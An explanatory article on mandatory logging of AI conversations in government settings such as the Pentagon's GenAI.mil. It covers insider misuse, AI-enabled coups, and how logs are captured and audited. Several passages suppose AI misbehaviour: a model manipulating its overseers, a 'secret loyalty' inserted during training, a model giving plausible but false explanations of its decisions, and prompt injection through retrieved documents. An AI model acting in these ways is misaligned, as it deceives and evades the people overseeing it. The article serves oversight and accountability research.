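# Mandatory logging of conversations with high-stakes AI in government facilities

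## Government AI facilities and the conversations they record

Mandatory logging of AI conversations requires operators of AI systems to record what people ask and what the systems answer. It matters most for high-stakes AI systems, whose misuse or malfunction could cause serious harm or whose advice informs serious government decisions. Some of these systems run, or may eventually run, in government-operated AI facilities, which are sites or networks where a state body controls access, regardless of who built the model. Most are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and reply in writing to written requests. A conversation log contains the text of both sides of a conversation, along with the time, the user and the model version.

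No government has disclosed its own project to build frontier AI, so most public evidence about logging in government comes from ordinary office chatbots and the companies that supply them. This evidence may not apply to more dangerous systems. A chatbot that helps with travel forms and a model that helps plan military operations could use the same logging software, but they differ in who uses them and in how much harm a leaked or missing log would cause.

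### GenAI.mil

The best-documented facility now in use belongs to the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. On 9 December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a website where soldiers, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial AI models. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) presented Google's Gemini for Government as the first of these models in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Users need the department's identity card, called a common access card, and a connection to its nonclassified network, as Lopez reported in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (2025). A green banner on the page reminds them what they may share. The card matters for logging because it lets the department tie a prompt to a named person.

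The department grades its cloud systems by the sensitivity of the data they may hold, using "Impact Levels". GenAI.mil works at Impact Level 5, the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified data, as Vincent (2026) explained in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, so state secrets should never appear there. Much of the work is paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting, according to a person at OpenAI familiar with its uses, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) cited in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*.

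Google was the platform's only AI provider until 31 August 2026, when the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government. Officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude. According to Vincent, that plan collapsed because Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and any use in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for every purpose it deemed lawful. The department then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and in August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had acted illegally. The dispute is relevant to logging because nobody can check whether a customer respects a ban on some use of a model without evidence of how its staff use the model, and on a government network the government controls most of that evidence.

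Use of the platform grew quickly. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said that the department had 80,000 AI users in December 2025 and that 1.5 million people were using GenAI.mil by the following June (DefenseScoop, 2026). CDAO (2026) put the total at over 1.6 million later that month, and the department counted 1.7 million by the end of August. Graham (2026), citing a top defence official, then reported more than 2 million users in one week. The earlier figures are running totals of everyone who had ever used the site. A weekly count cannot exceed the running total, so either several hundred thousand people joined in the three weeks after ChatGPT and Grok arrived, or the department counts users in more than one way.

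The number of prompts is less certain. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported more than 57 million by May 2026, along with 6.9 million uploaded documents and 870,000 sessions with AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks. The magazine took the 57 million figure from a LinkedIn post by the department's research and engineering office. The department's formal announcements of May and June give only "tens of millions of prompts", which is consistent with that figure but doesn't confirm it. If the figure is right, the 1.3 million people who had used the platform by then had written an average of about 44 prompts each in a little over five months, or roughly two a week for someone who joined on the first day.

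### Classified networks and testing institutes

GenAI.mil shows how an ordinary government chatbot works at scale, but high-stakes conversations are more likely on classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from May 2026, named SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as the eight companies that would deploy their AI technology on those networks. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which holds information up to the secret level, and Impact Level 7, the next level up. Military users had received OpenAI and SpaceX tools before then, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*.

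The public knows little about what staff do under these agreements. The department named warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise operations" as the purposes, which excludes very little. Federal News Network noted in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) that it was unclear how the department would use the new tools. The usage figures in the department's announcement cover only GenAI.mil.

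Governments also run institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. They are an unusual case for logging because their testers deliberately try to draw harmful answers out of models, so transcripts that would alarm a security officer elsewhere are routine. Who holds the transcripts depends on whose computers run the model, which may be the developer's rather than the institute's.

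### A proposed national project

A centralised government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area, is so far only a proposal. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) worked out how such a project might limit its own dangers, but took no position on whether the project is likely or wise.

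Her design puts a civilian-led board of technical experts at the top and has Congress give it binding authority. The project would need the board's approval to train a large model at a new scale of computing power or to use a finished model for specified kinds of research. At set checkpoints, the technical teams would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed. One checkpoint would come whenever staff wanted to give a model access to more systems or data. The board would also have the same access to data centres, information and personnel as contractors on site.

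Hastings-Woodhouse placed two separate teams below the board. An internal audit team would check that the project follows its safety rules and that those rules work. It might be a special inspector general, a watchdog the US government sometimes creates for a single programme. Ordinary inspectors general have a legal right to see agency records and can subpoena information. A risk monitoring team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. She kept it apart from the people who manage the risks, because those who decide whether to go on have reasons to underestimate the danger.

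Technical teams would report to these bodies at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse pointed to CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence messages, which in its first year cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff could raise safety concerns through a dissent channel that would oblige the project to resolve the dispute, and a surrogate would speak for anyone who wanted to stay anonymous. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once through a single duty officer, who would have no contact with the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people.

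Hastings-Woodhouse's seven safety features do not include a log of what people and the model write to each other, though several would work badly without one. Auditors can use their right to see records only if someone kept them, and an investigator who suspected the model of manipulating its overseers would have to read what it wrote to them. She also wanted plans for dealing with an "internal coup", in which a group inside the project uses the AI to seize power. Such a group would probably have to ask the model for help, and others in the project might not see the request.

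### What one exchange leaves behind

In the simplest case, a person types a question, called the prompt, and a model replies. The prompt often reaches the model together with other text. Gemini for Government uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and gives them to the model along with the question. It can also draw on Google Search, and users upload their own files. The model may therefore work from many pages when the user typed a single line. Someone who later reads only that line and the answer may not be able to tell why the model answered as it did.

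The text of a conversation comes with metadata, which records who wrote, when, to which model and for how long. The model's name is more informative now that GenAI.mil users can choose among three suppliers instead of one. Grok for Government itself has "auto", "fast" and "expert" modes, MeriTalk reported, and the same question may get a different answer in each.

Agents leave much more behind. An agent carries out a task in many steps, using software tools, with little human input. Each action it takes through other software, such as opening a file or running a program, is a tool call. Many models also write a reasoning trace, which is text they produce for themselves before they answer or act. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, described an agent that cut a cyber workflow from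 100 hours to 15. In work of that kind, a person might write one instruction at the start and read one result at the end. A log of the conversation alone would miss the steps in between, which include nearly everything an investigator would want to know.

### Recording, retaining, monitoring and reviewing

People use "logging" for four activities, which a facility can combine in different ways. Recording means that software writes an exchange to storage. Retention means keeping that copy for a set time, called the retention period. Monitoring means that software scans exchanges for signs of trouble, such as a request for help with a nerve agent, and raises an alert if it finds any. Review means that a person reads a transcript and judges what happened.

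Recording, retention and monitoring can all run for years without a human reader. Similarly, an office security system may film all night, keep the footage for a month and sound an alarm when it detects motion, but usually nobody watches the footage. Each activity can also occur without some of the others. A filter can scan every prompt and then discard it, which is monitoring without retention. An archive can hold ten years of transcripts that no software ever scans. A law that requires an agency to "log" conversations may therefore require it to store them without specifying whether anyone must read them.

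Public statements about GenAI.mil mostly concern retention. CDO Magazine listed "persistent chat histories" among its features, so the platform stores at least some conversations for users to return to. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that ChatGPT Mil keeps its data within its own environment and that the data will not be used to train OpenAI's models. These reports leave open how long the department keeps a conversation, whether software scans it, and who may open it. A chat history also differs from an audit trail, a time-ordered record of actions kept so that someone else can check them later. If users can delete their chat histories, those histories are of little use as an audit trail.

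### An official with a sensitive plan

In a hypothetical case, an official in a defence department has access to a restricted model on a classified network, which most of her colleagues cannot use. Her superior has asked for a plan to take control of a large city's telephone and data networks in an emergency. She uploads three internal documents and asks the model which legal powers would apply, how many people the operation would need, and which offices would have to know beforehand. The model answers at length. She then has an agent search a staff directory and draft a timetable.

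All this may be routine contingency planning. But someone preparing an unlawful seizure of power could type the same words, with a very different reason for asking who must know beforehand. The transcript may not be enough to tell the two apart.

The answer may also be more sensitive than anything she uploaded. Garrett Lee, who sells security products to governments for the technology company Broadcom, gave a hypothetical example. A military organisation gives an AI system access to its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments, each properly protected. Somebody then asks which units are most likely to face readiness problems in the next 60 days, and the system produces a list of weak points that no single document contained. Lee has a commercial interest in making this point, but it holds regardless. In the official's case, the log would contain both her three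 documents and a worked-out plan that had not existed before.

Many people might later want that transcript. The official might want it to resume her work, or to show that she only did what her superior asked. The superior might want to know what she told the model in his name. Security officers would look in it for signs of a leak or a plot, and an inspector general would look for signs that the order itself was unlawful. If the model cited a legal power that does not exist, the engineers who built it would want to see how that happened. A legislative committee or a court could demand the text years later, and archivists might have a duty to keep it for historians. Journalists would request it under freedom-of-information law, and foreign intelligence services would try to steal it.

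## Why operators record every conversation

Operators record conversations for five main purposes: catching misuse by insiders, keeping a small group from using the AI to seize power, detecting misbehaviour by the AI, documenting the reasons for decisions, and protecting secrets. A log that serves one purpose may be useless for another. Much of the reasoning behind these purposes concerns AI companies or future systems far stronger than today's, so applying it to an existing government network is partly guesswork.

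### Misuse by insiders

An insider already has an identity card and a reason to be on the network, so the barriers that keep strangers out don't stop her. The operator can only examine what she does with the system. The log must therefore include the full text of her requests and the answers, the files she uploaded, and her identity in a form that links her sessions.

The links between sessions matter because a single conversation may look harmless. In Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examined how a few people might use advanced AI to take over a state. They noted that some steps towards a coup resemble legal activities such as lobbying, and that some patterns emerge only over many sessions. They therefore recommended that AI projects log activity systematically and review it afterwards, alongside information about each user's role and duties,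 to supplement the model's own refusals and any real-time monitoring.

A user's role matters most for dual-use requests, which can serve legitimate and illegitimate purposes equally well. Someone who asks a model to find a weakness in a computer system may want to repair the system or break into it. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to the people whose job is to make them. For AI research, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggested that models could help with dual-use work by default, while the operator logs the work, reviews it carefully and checks it against the requester's official duties. Alternatively, the model could refuse until several people had signed off.

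How soon the logs should be reviewed depends on how quickly harm would follow. A review a week later may be soon enough to stop a plan that takes months, but it is too late if the user has already copied the model and left. The reviewer should know what the user's job requires and should not report to the user's boss. The internal audit team in Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a national project would meet both requirements.

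The official with the emergency plan passes the duty check because her superior asked for the plan, which makes her requests part of her duties. Any wrongdoing would lie in the superior's order, and his duties are broader and vaguer than hers. The check therefore gets weaker towards the top of the hierarchy. A defence minister, for example, could plausibly claim that almost any question to a military model fell within his job.

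### Seizure of power by a small group

The top of the hierarchy is where Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect the trouble to start. They think that the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Their case for showing transcripts to outsiders runs roughly like this:

1. Future AI will surpass top human experts in skills that help people seize power, such as strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking.
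2. Access to the strongest systems may narrow to a few people.
3. When many people have these capabilities, they can keep one another in check. A few people with exclusive access would gain unusual power over everyone else.
4. Operators should therefore share the capabilities widely, but some are too dangerous to share with everyone.
5. Where trusted outsiders do not get a capability themselves, they should at least be able to monitor its use. The operator should save logs and transcripts and share them with several of these outsiders.

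The first premise is a forecast, and the three authors concede that nobody knows how far AI will outdo people at politics and strategy. They think the chance that it will is high enough to justify precautions. For the second premise, they argue that the rising cost of building models and the automation of AI research could leave only senior leaders with access to the best systems. Those leaders could also demand unmonitored access, citing productivity, legal liability or national security.

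Some unequal access already exists. According to Forethought's 2026 post *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a US executive order will give parts of the government privileged access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. This head start is much weaker than the exclusive access described in the third premise, though it could matter more if AI progress sped up.

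The last step of the argument is the weakest, because transcripts give outsiders information but not an equal capability. If a model's advice is better than any human strategist's, human readers may not see where it leads. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar partly anticipated this. They treat monitoring as a fallback where sharing access is too dangerous, and for hacking capabilities they want several reviewers with AI help. But that help has to be roughly as capable as the system under review, and the argument began from the worry that outsiders will lack such systems.

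For this purpose, the log has to include the leaders' own exchanges. It should also show which version of the model they used, particularly if it had no guardrails, and how much computing power they had. Somebody must read the log before the group can act. The three authors would have the AI alert independent parties as soon as anyone asks for help with a coup. Because a single reader might be part of the plot, they would share information about sensitive uses with employees, officials in the executive, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes.

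### Misbehaviour by the AI

An AI system can also do harm that nobody asked for. The user's request may be innocent in that case, so investigators need the tool calls and the reasoning trace. Agents act faster than people can read, so software has to check the logs first and alert engineers who can shut the system down. To stop any harm, the software has to do its check within seconds.

Forethought's 2026 post describes AI systems as "in principle much more auditable than humans", since a model writes out its reasoning as it works and other AI systems can search that record for signs of trouble. This may not hold in practice, because the written reasoning may leave out whatever actually led to the action.

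The post proposes that Congress require comprehensive logging of government AI use and designate the logs as federal records, so that the law on preserving government documents would cover them. It also proposes automatically flagging suspicious AI behaviour to oversight bodies, ideally ones like congressional committees or the FISA courts, which rule in secret on requests for foreign-intelligence surveillance. The agency whose system misbehaved would then not control the alerts.

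As worded, though, the flagging proposal covers only the AI's behaviour, not the user's. An AI that helps a plotter with a series of lawful-looking tasks may do nothing the software would flag. Forethought itself warns that even a perfectly aligned AI would be catastrophic if it helped someone stage a coup. To catch that person, the software would also have to flag suspicious requests.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar add a harder case that they call a secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its institution but works for somebody else. An executive might order the AI systems that build the next model to insert such a loyalty, so Davidson and his coauthors want AI projects to log and review internal use for signs of tampering. For a government facility, the most important conversations may therefore take place at the developer, months before the model reaches the government's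 network. Using AI for audits is also a risk, because in a single national project the auditing systems might share the loyalty they are supposed to find.

### Grounds of decisions

Courts and auditors usually review decisions well after they are made. Someone who loses a disability benefit may challenge the decision months later, and a judge will want to know what it was based on. The log needs to include the model's version, the documents it worked from, its answer, and what the responsible official did with that answer. Speed hardly matters for this purpose, but operators have to keep the record until somebody asks for it.

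Even a perfect transcript may not contain the reasons for an AI's decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) starts from how American law has supervised expert agencies since 1887. Judges who cannot evaluate the science themselves require the agency to compile a record of what it considered and why, and they review that record. When an AI makes the decision, its reasons exist, if anywhere, in patterns of activity inside the model that people cannot yet interpret. An agency could ask the model to explain its decision, but the model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with what drove the decision, or cite evidence that does not exist.

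Caputo concluded that AI-assisted government needs a new kind of record, which he called a Model and System Dossier. An agency would prepare one whenever it adopts an AI system that it will rely on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would describe what the system does and how much say humans have, where its data came from, how well it performs for different groups of people, how testers tried to break it, and how the agency will watch for declining performance. It would also name the officials responsible and list every change to the system. If a change significantly altered outcomes, the agency would have to update the dossier and give notice. The amount of detail would depend on the stakes.

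Courts would then practise what Caputo calls "deference to audit". Judges would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable if independent auditors had confirmed that the agency tested and monitored its system to a set standard. A claimant could still win by finding a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed.

A court would often need a conversation log as well as the dossier, because the dossier documents the system and not what it did on a particular day. The dossier might show that version 4 of a model wrongly rejected a certain kind of claim, but only the log would show whether version 4 handled a given claimant's case. Logs would also help with another of Caputo's worries, that officials who are supposed to check the AI simply agree with it. He suggests random audits for officials who approve recommendations faster than they could have read them, and monitoring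 how often each official overrules the system. Both require a record of individual decisions.

Caputo admits that his scheme could become another layer of paperwork. He says it will fail unless the cost of auditing grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. The scheme also doesn't cover some dangerous uses. Contingency planning on a classified military network is neither rulemaking nor deciding cases, so the official's city plan would not trigger a dossier.

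### Secrets

While the system is running, security officers use the log to check whether anyone is entering documents that do not belong there or asking for information outside their own work. Software must compare each request with the user's clearance and raise an alert within minutes. After a leak, officers use the log to work out what a suspect saw. They need the answers as well as the questions, because the answers may be more sensitive. Only people cleared for the most sensitive answer can do this review, so there will be few reviewers.

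The model itself is also a secret worth guarding. One way to prevent unauthorised use of guardrail-free models, according to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is to make them available only through an interface that logs and monitors what people do. They stress that such measures must work against even the most senior insiders, who may be able to demand permissions that nobody else has.

Secrecy can also work against the other purposes of logging. Forethought notes that government contracts often require zero data retention, so the AI supplier keeps no copy of prompts or answers. This is a sensible way to keep state secrets off a company's servers, but it leaves the government with the only log and removes an outside party that could have noticed misuse.

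### Why advocates want everything recorded

Advocates of total recording oppose logging only the conversations that look important, even though it would save operators a great deal of trouble, because whoever selects the conversations can leave things out. A leader who can exempt "routine" or "personal" exchanges could hide a plot by labeling it as one of these. A missing hour is also suspicious when everything is supposed to be recorded, whereas under selective logging it may just mean that nothing important happened.

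Operators also record every conversation because they may not learn which ones matter until later. A question about staff rotas at a telephone exchange may seem unimportant until somebody cuts off the telephones. No filter could have picked it out when it was asked, because the event that made it important had not happened yet. LawAI, which studies law and AI, says that nobody can write rules for how government AI should behave in every scenario, and that even an AI that obeys the law can exploit the gaps. Anyone writing rules for which conversations to log would face a similar difficulty.

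The hindsight argument alone would also justify recording every telephone call and corridor conversation in the ministry, which hardly anyone wants, so advocates need a reason to treat AI differently. The best one is that AI reduces the number of human witnesses. An official planning to take over a city's networks once needed lawyers, engineers and clerks, any of whom might have refused to help or told someone. Forethought gives the example of South Korea in 2024, where several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. An official with a capable AI can do much of the planning alone. Although a log cannot refuse an order, it can provide some of the evidence those witnesses would have given.

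Without logs, outsiders have few ways to learn how officials use AI. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) looked for traces of AI-assisted writing in public government documents from several countries, including China. These traces were nearly absent in 2021, but by 2026 they were statistically significant in four of the ten sources. This is useful evidence that officials write with AI, but it cannot show what a ministry asked a model in private.

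Advocates are less clear about how much they want recorded than their language suggests. Forethought gives comprehensive logging one line in a long list of ideas and does not say whether it includes tool calls, reasoning traces or deleted drafts. The transcript-sharing proposal in *AI-Enabled Coups* concerns powerful capabilities that others do not have. The argument about witnesses is much stronger for a restricted model that can plan a military operation than for a chatbot that fills in travel forms.

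### Deterrence and the control of the log

A log deters people only if they expect someone to read it and act. Suppose a wrongdoer gains *G* if he succeeds and loses *L* if someone stops him, which happens with probability *p*. He is better off not trying if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*. If the gain is a tenth of the loss, as it might be for a clerk who looks up a neighbour, a 10% chance of being stopped is enough to deter him. If the gain is ten times the loss, as it might be for someone trying to take over a country, *p* has to exceed about 91%. Someone must open the right transcript, understand it and intervene before the coup succeeds, because nobody will punish him afterwards. If each of these steps succeeds 80% of the time, given that the one before it did, *p* is only about 51%.

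The numbers are invented, but the contrast between the clerk and the usurper does not depend on their exact values. Someone who reads the logs but has no power to act on them is not much use either. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, has its users specify what authority overseers have, and its healthcare example includes the power to restrict a system's deployment or impose sanctions. It also lists delayed reporting and incomplete data among the ways oversight tools such as audit logs fail.

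Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act if they happened to get an easy chance. Even safeguards that a determined person could remove may prevent most such chances from arising. This argument is plausible, but it is based on reasoning about motives and includes no data on whether logging has deterred anyone.

Determined leaders are a bigger problem because they may control the log meant to restrain them. A head of state could order the recording to stop or appoint a loyal reviewer. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards, but argue that some are hard to remove alone, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself and other powerful people would resist losing sight of what the leader is doing. They also argue that leaders will find it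 harder to justify removing safeguards that barely reduce productivity.

The point about suppliers is weaker now than in 2025, when the three authors called contracts between companies and governments a particularly promising way to spread influence. A government that dislikes a company's terms can sign with another, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic insisted on limits. Forethought's 2026 post says that companies are not well placed to police government use, and puts more weight on Congress and the courts. That view seems sounder, but those bodies can police government use only if they receive alerts or copies of the log that the executive cannot block.

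A log that nobody can switch off still gives power to whoever reads it. Suppose the official begins to doubt her orders and asks the model how to report her superior to an inspector general. A complete log records that question too, and if her superior can read it, he learns of the complaint before she makes it. Officials who expect this may stop asking. Software that searches millions of conversations for plotters could just as easily search them for dissenters. Forethought itself warns that AI could make it cheap to process surveillance data and prosecute political enemies on an unprecedented scale.

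The advocates' main answer is to divide access so that no single office or party controls the people who read the logs. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would give access to legislators from all major parties and forbid using government AI for partisan ends. Forethought also supports privacy technology and wants whistleblowers in national security to be free to talk to Congress. Privacy tools cannot help an official whose employer records everything she types, though they may protect citizens. The right to talk to Congress would help her more, if she can find out about it without asking the model.

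## How a complete record is captured, and what it misses

When the official with the emergency plan sends her request, it passes through several machines. The operator can copy it at each one, but none of the copies is complete. Governments rarely publish how they log activity on classified networks, though requests take much the same route wherever people use a model over a network.

### From keyboard to archive

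Monitoring software on the official's computer can record the files she attaches, the drafts she deletes before sending, and the paragraphs she pastes from the answer into an email. It can also record what appeared on her screen, which may differ from what the model wrote if she stopped the answer halfway. It cannot record the instructions the operator adds to her request, the passages that search software attaches to it, or the work an agent does on a remote server. It works only on computers the agency manages.

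The request then usually crosses a network gateway, a checkpoint for traffic between users' computers and other services. Gateway logs show which computer contacted which service, when, and how much data it sent. Most of this traffic is encrypted, so the gateway can record the conversation only if the agency has set it up to decrypt the traffic. The gateway can also detect connections to AI services the agency never approved, which would not appear in the approved service's logs.

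Logging at the model server captures the most information. Software there can save exactly what the model received, including hidden instructions and earlier parts of the conversation, along with the model version, the reasoning trace and the full answer. But the log may not name the user. Some applications connect to the model through one account for all their users, so the server log attributes an official's request to the application unless the application passes on her name.

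The last capture point is the tool layer, the software that acts on the model's behalf. A language model cannot open a file itself, so it writes a request that other software carries out or refuses. The server log records the request, but only the tool log shows what happened, such as whether a file was actually deleted. The tool log alone would show that an agent searched the staff directory at 14:07, but not why.

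To join these copies, the operator needs an identifier that stays with the request from the application to the last tool call. Otherwise investigators have to match entries by time, which is hard when thousands of people use the system at once. The joined record then goes to an archive.

Operators also have to decide whether the model should keep answering when the archive fails. Letting it continue gives unrecorded access to anyone who can break the logger, but stopping it means a full disk can cut off a whole ministry. For a chatbot that helps with travel forms, an unrecorded hour is probably less harmful than an outage. For a restricted model on a classified network, it seems better to refuse any request until the archive has stored it, although a commander in an emergency might disagree.

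### A sample log entry

Suppose the official asks an agent to work out who should be told about the plan. A full log entry for that exchange might contain the following details, which are invented for this example.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| User identity | Card 40718, deputy head of planning; agent 3 acting on her behalf |
| Time | 12 May, 14:06:31 to 14:07:58 |
| Model version | Requested "standard"; version 4.2 answered |
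| System instructions | Use approved documents only. Ask the user before saving or sending anything. |
| Prompt | Find the head of each office in section 4 and draft a timetable for informing them. |
| Retrieved documents | Emergency network plan, revision 7, section 4, with full text |
| Reasoning trace | Section 4 lists nine offices. The directory has two heads for network operations, so use the later appointment. |
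| Tool calls | Searched directory for nine offices, found ten names; saved file "timetable, draft 1" |
| Answer | A timetable with nine names and the legal office last |
| Human approval | User approved saving the file at 14:07:52, four seconds after the request |

An investigator might start with the model's answer, because informing the lawyers last could be a way to stop them from objecting. The prompt shows that the official did not ask for this order. The emergency plan may list the offices in the same order, which would be an innocent explanation. But someone may have revised the plan since May, so the log needs the text the model received, not just a link to the document. A retrieved document can also contain hidden instructions that hijack an agent, an attack called prompt injection.

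The operator writes the system instructions, which users normally don't see. If an administrator had added a line telling the model to leave lawyers until last, suspicion would shift from the official to the administrator. The model version could also point to a defect, which would be a more likely explanation than a plot if version 4.2 put the legal office last in every timetable. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an industry logging format still in development, has separate fields for the model that an application requested and the model that generated the response, since the two can differ.

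The reasoning trace might explain the order directly, but in this entry it explains only the choice between two names. The tool calls help show how far any harm has spread. Here the agent saved a file but sent no messages, so it has not contacted anyone on the timetable.

The time matters if the official says she was following orders. If the log shows that she started on 12 May and her superior's written request is dated 14 May, she started before he asked. The identity field should distinguish her from her agent. If the agent used her account, the directory's log would show her making nine searches in a second or two. A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research describes proposals for agents to act explicitly "on behalf of" a user and remain identifiable as agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

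The approval field shows that the official took four seconds to approve a file with nine entries, so she may not have read it. OpenTelemetry's fields for model and tool calls don't include human approval or the user's identity, so an agency that adopts the format would have to add both.

### Why rerunning the prompt may not reproduce the answer

Storing only the prompt and the model version would save space, but rerunning the prompt may not reproduce the original response. A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the software normally picks each token partly at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

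In practice, a model may not produce the same text each time it is given the same prompt, even at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

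The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer may calculate 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1 but (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when it rounds 0.1 + 10²⁰. Model servers process several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. If two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide between them, and every later token depends on that choice. The official's answer could therefore depend on how busy the server was at 14:06, which the log of her conversation would not show.

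After Thinking Machines made the order of addition independent of the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after some tuning. A government might accept that delay for a restricted model, but saving the answer is still easier than regenerating it. To rerun the official's prompt, the government would also need the old model, its settings, the system instructions and the retrieved text, so it would have to store most of the log anyway. The staff directory might also have changed since the agent searched it.

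### How much text to keep

Published guidance differs on how much of a conversation an operator should store. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a logging system with three layers: capture, store and use. In the capture layer, small programs called emitters report events such as a training run, a change of settings or a request to the model. People add their own decisions, such as approving a model for use or waiving a safety rule, and their reasons. The store layer keeps these records in a file that can only be added to, and a hash chain links each entry to the previous one so that later changes can be detected. The use layer lets auditors check the file, reconstruct a model's history and export evidence. The system can also log each export to record who looked at what.

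Every event has the same core fields, including its time, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. This makes the trail useful for investigating the system. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later judge unsuitable for the customer. The trail would show which version was live, which settings it used and who approved it. The bank would still have to analyse other logs and interview staff to learn why this customer got bad advice.

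Ojewale and colleagues prefer metadata to raw text to protect privacy. Their test software records a hash (a short code computed from the text) of each request and answer, and can add a short preview. A hash would help the official prove that a transcript she produced was genuine, but if she produced nothing, an inspector could not learn from the hash what she had asked. The design also allows entries to point to fuller logs with stricter access controls, and a high-stakes system needs those fuller logs. The paper shows that developers can build such a trail with little extra code, but leaves the question of whether having one changes anyone's behaviour to future studies.

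OpenTelemetry likewise recommends keeping text in separate storage when a live system handles sensitive data. By default, however, it records no instructions, inputs or outputs. An agency that installed standard logging tools and never changed the settings could record times and model names but no conversations.

The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025), a memo from its chief information officer, tells owners of Army AI systems to retain all user interactions, including prompts and AI-generated content, as official records. They must capture successive versions and feedback as well as inputs and outputs, so the log would include an official's failed attempts at a question. But the memo also tells owners to identify which parts of an exchange qualify as records, which would be unnecessary if every part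 did.

The memo is most workable if read as asking owners to capture everything first and classify it afterwards, since a prompt must be saved before anyone can classify it. But the memo does not mention tool calls or reasoning traces, so an owner could follow it closely and still lose most of what an agent did. It also applies only to the Army, while GenAI.mil belongs to the wider department.

Bengio and colleagues cover agents much better. Under their auditability principle, authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, while it works and afterwards. Developers should log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. The traces should include plans the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. In the official's case, a rejected plan to inform the lawyers first would be worth finding.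 But software can record only the model's own description of how a document influenced it, and that description may be wrong.

The principle also lets users inspect what an agent did for them, so the official could spot a mistake before an inspector did. It is based on company practice and existing government frameworks rather than on trials in which investigators tried to reconstruct an agent's work from its logs. It is therefore good guidance on what to save, but weaker evidence that the saved material will be enough to reconstruct that work.

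### Use outside the approved platform

The official could also avoid the approved system and ask a public chatbot. Bloomberg Law called this "shadow AI" in *Cyber Chief's ChatGPT Use Reveals 'Shadow AI' Risks* (2026). The article was about Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US government networks.

Gottumukkala reportedly uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. The files were not classified but were marked "for official use only", and the uploads set off automated alerts, according to The Independent's *Trump's head of cyber security uploaded 'sensitive' materials to a public ChatGPT*, which relied on unnamed officials who spoke to Politico. In August, senior officials at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, reviewed whether the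 uploads had done any harm. The Independent described the outcome as unknown. CISA said it blocks ChatGPT by default, but that Gottumukkala had a temporary exception, with the department's controls in place, and last used ChatGPT in mid-July.

If the reports are right, an agency can detect some use of public chatbots without controlling the chatbot. But an alert contains much less information than a transcript. Anything Gottumukkala asked about the documents, and any reply from ChatGPT, went through OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI, not CISA, decides what to keep.

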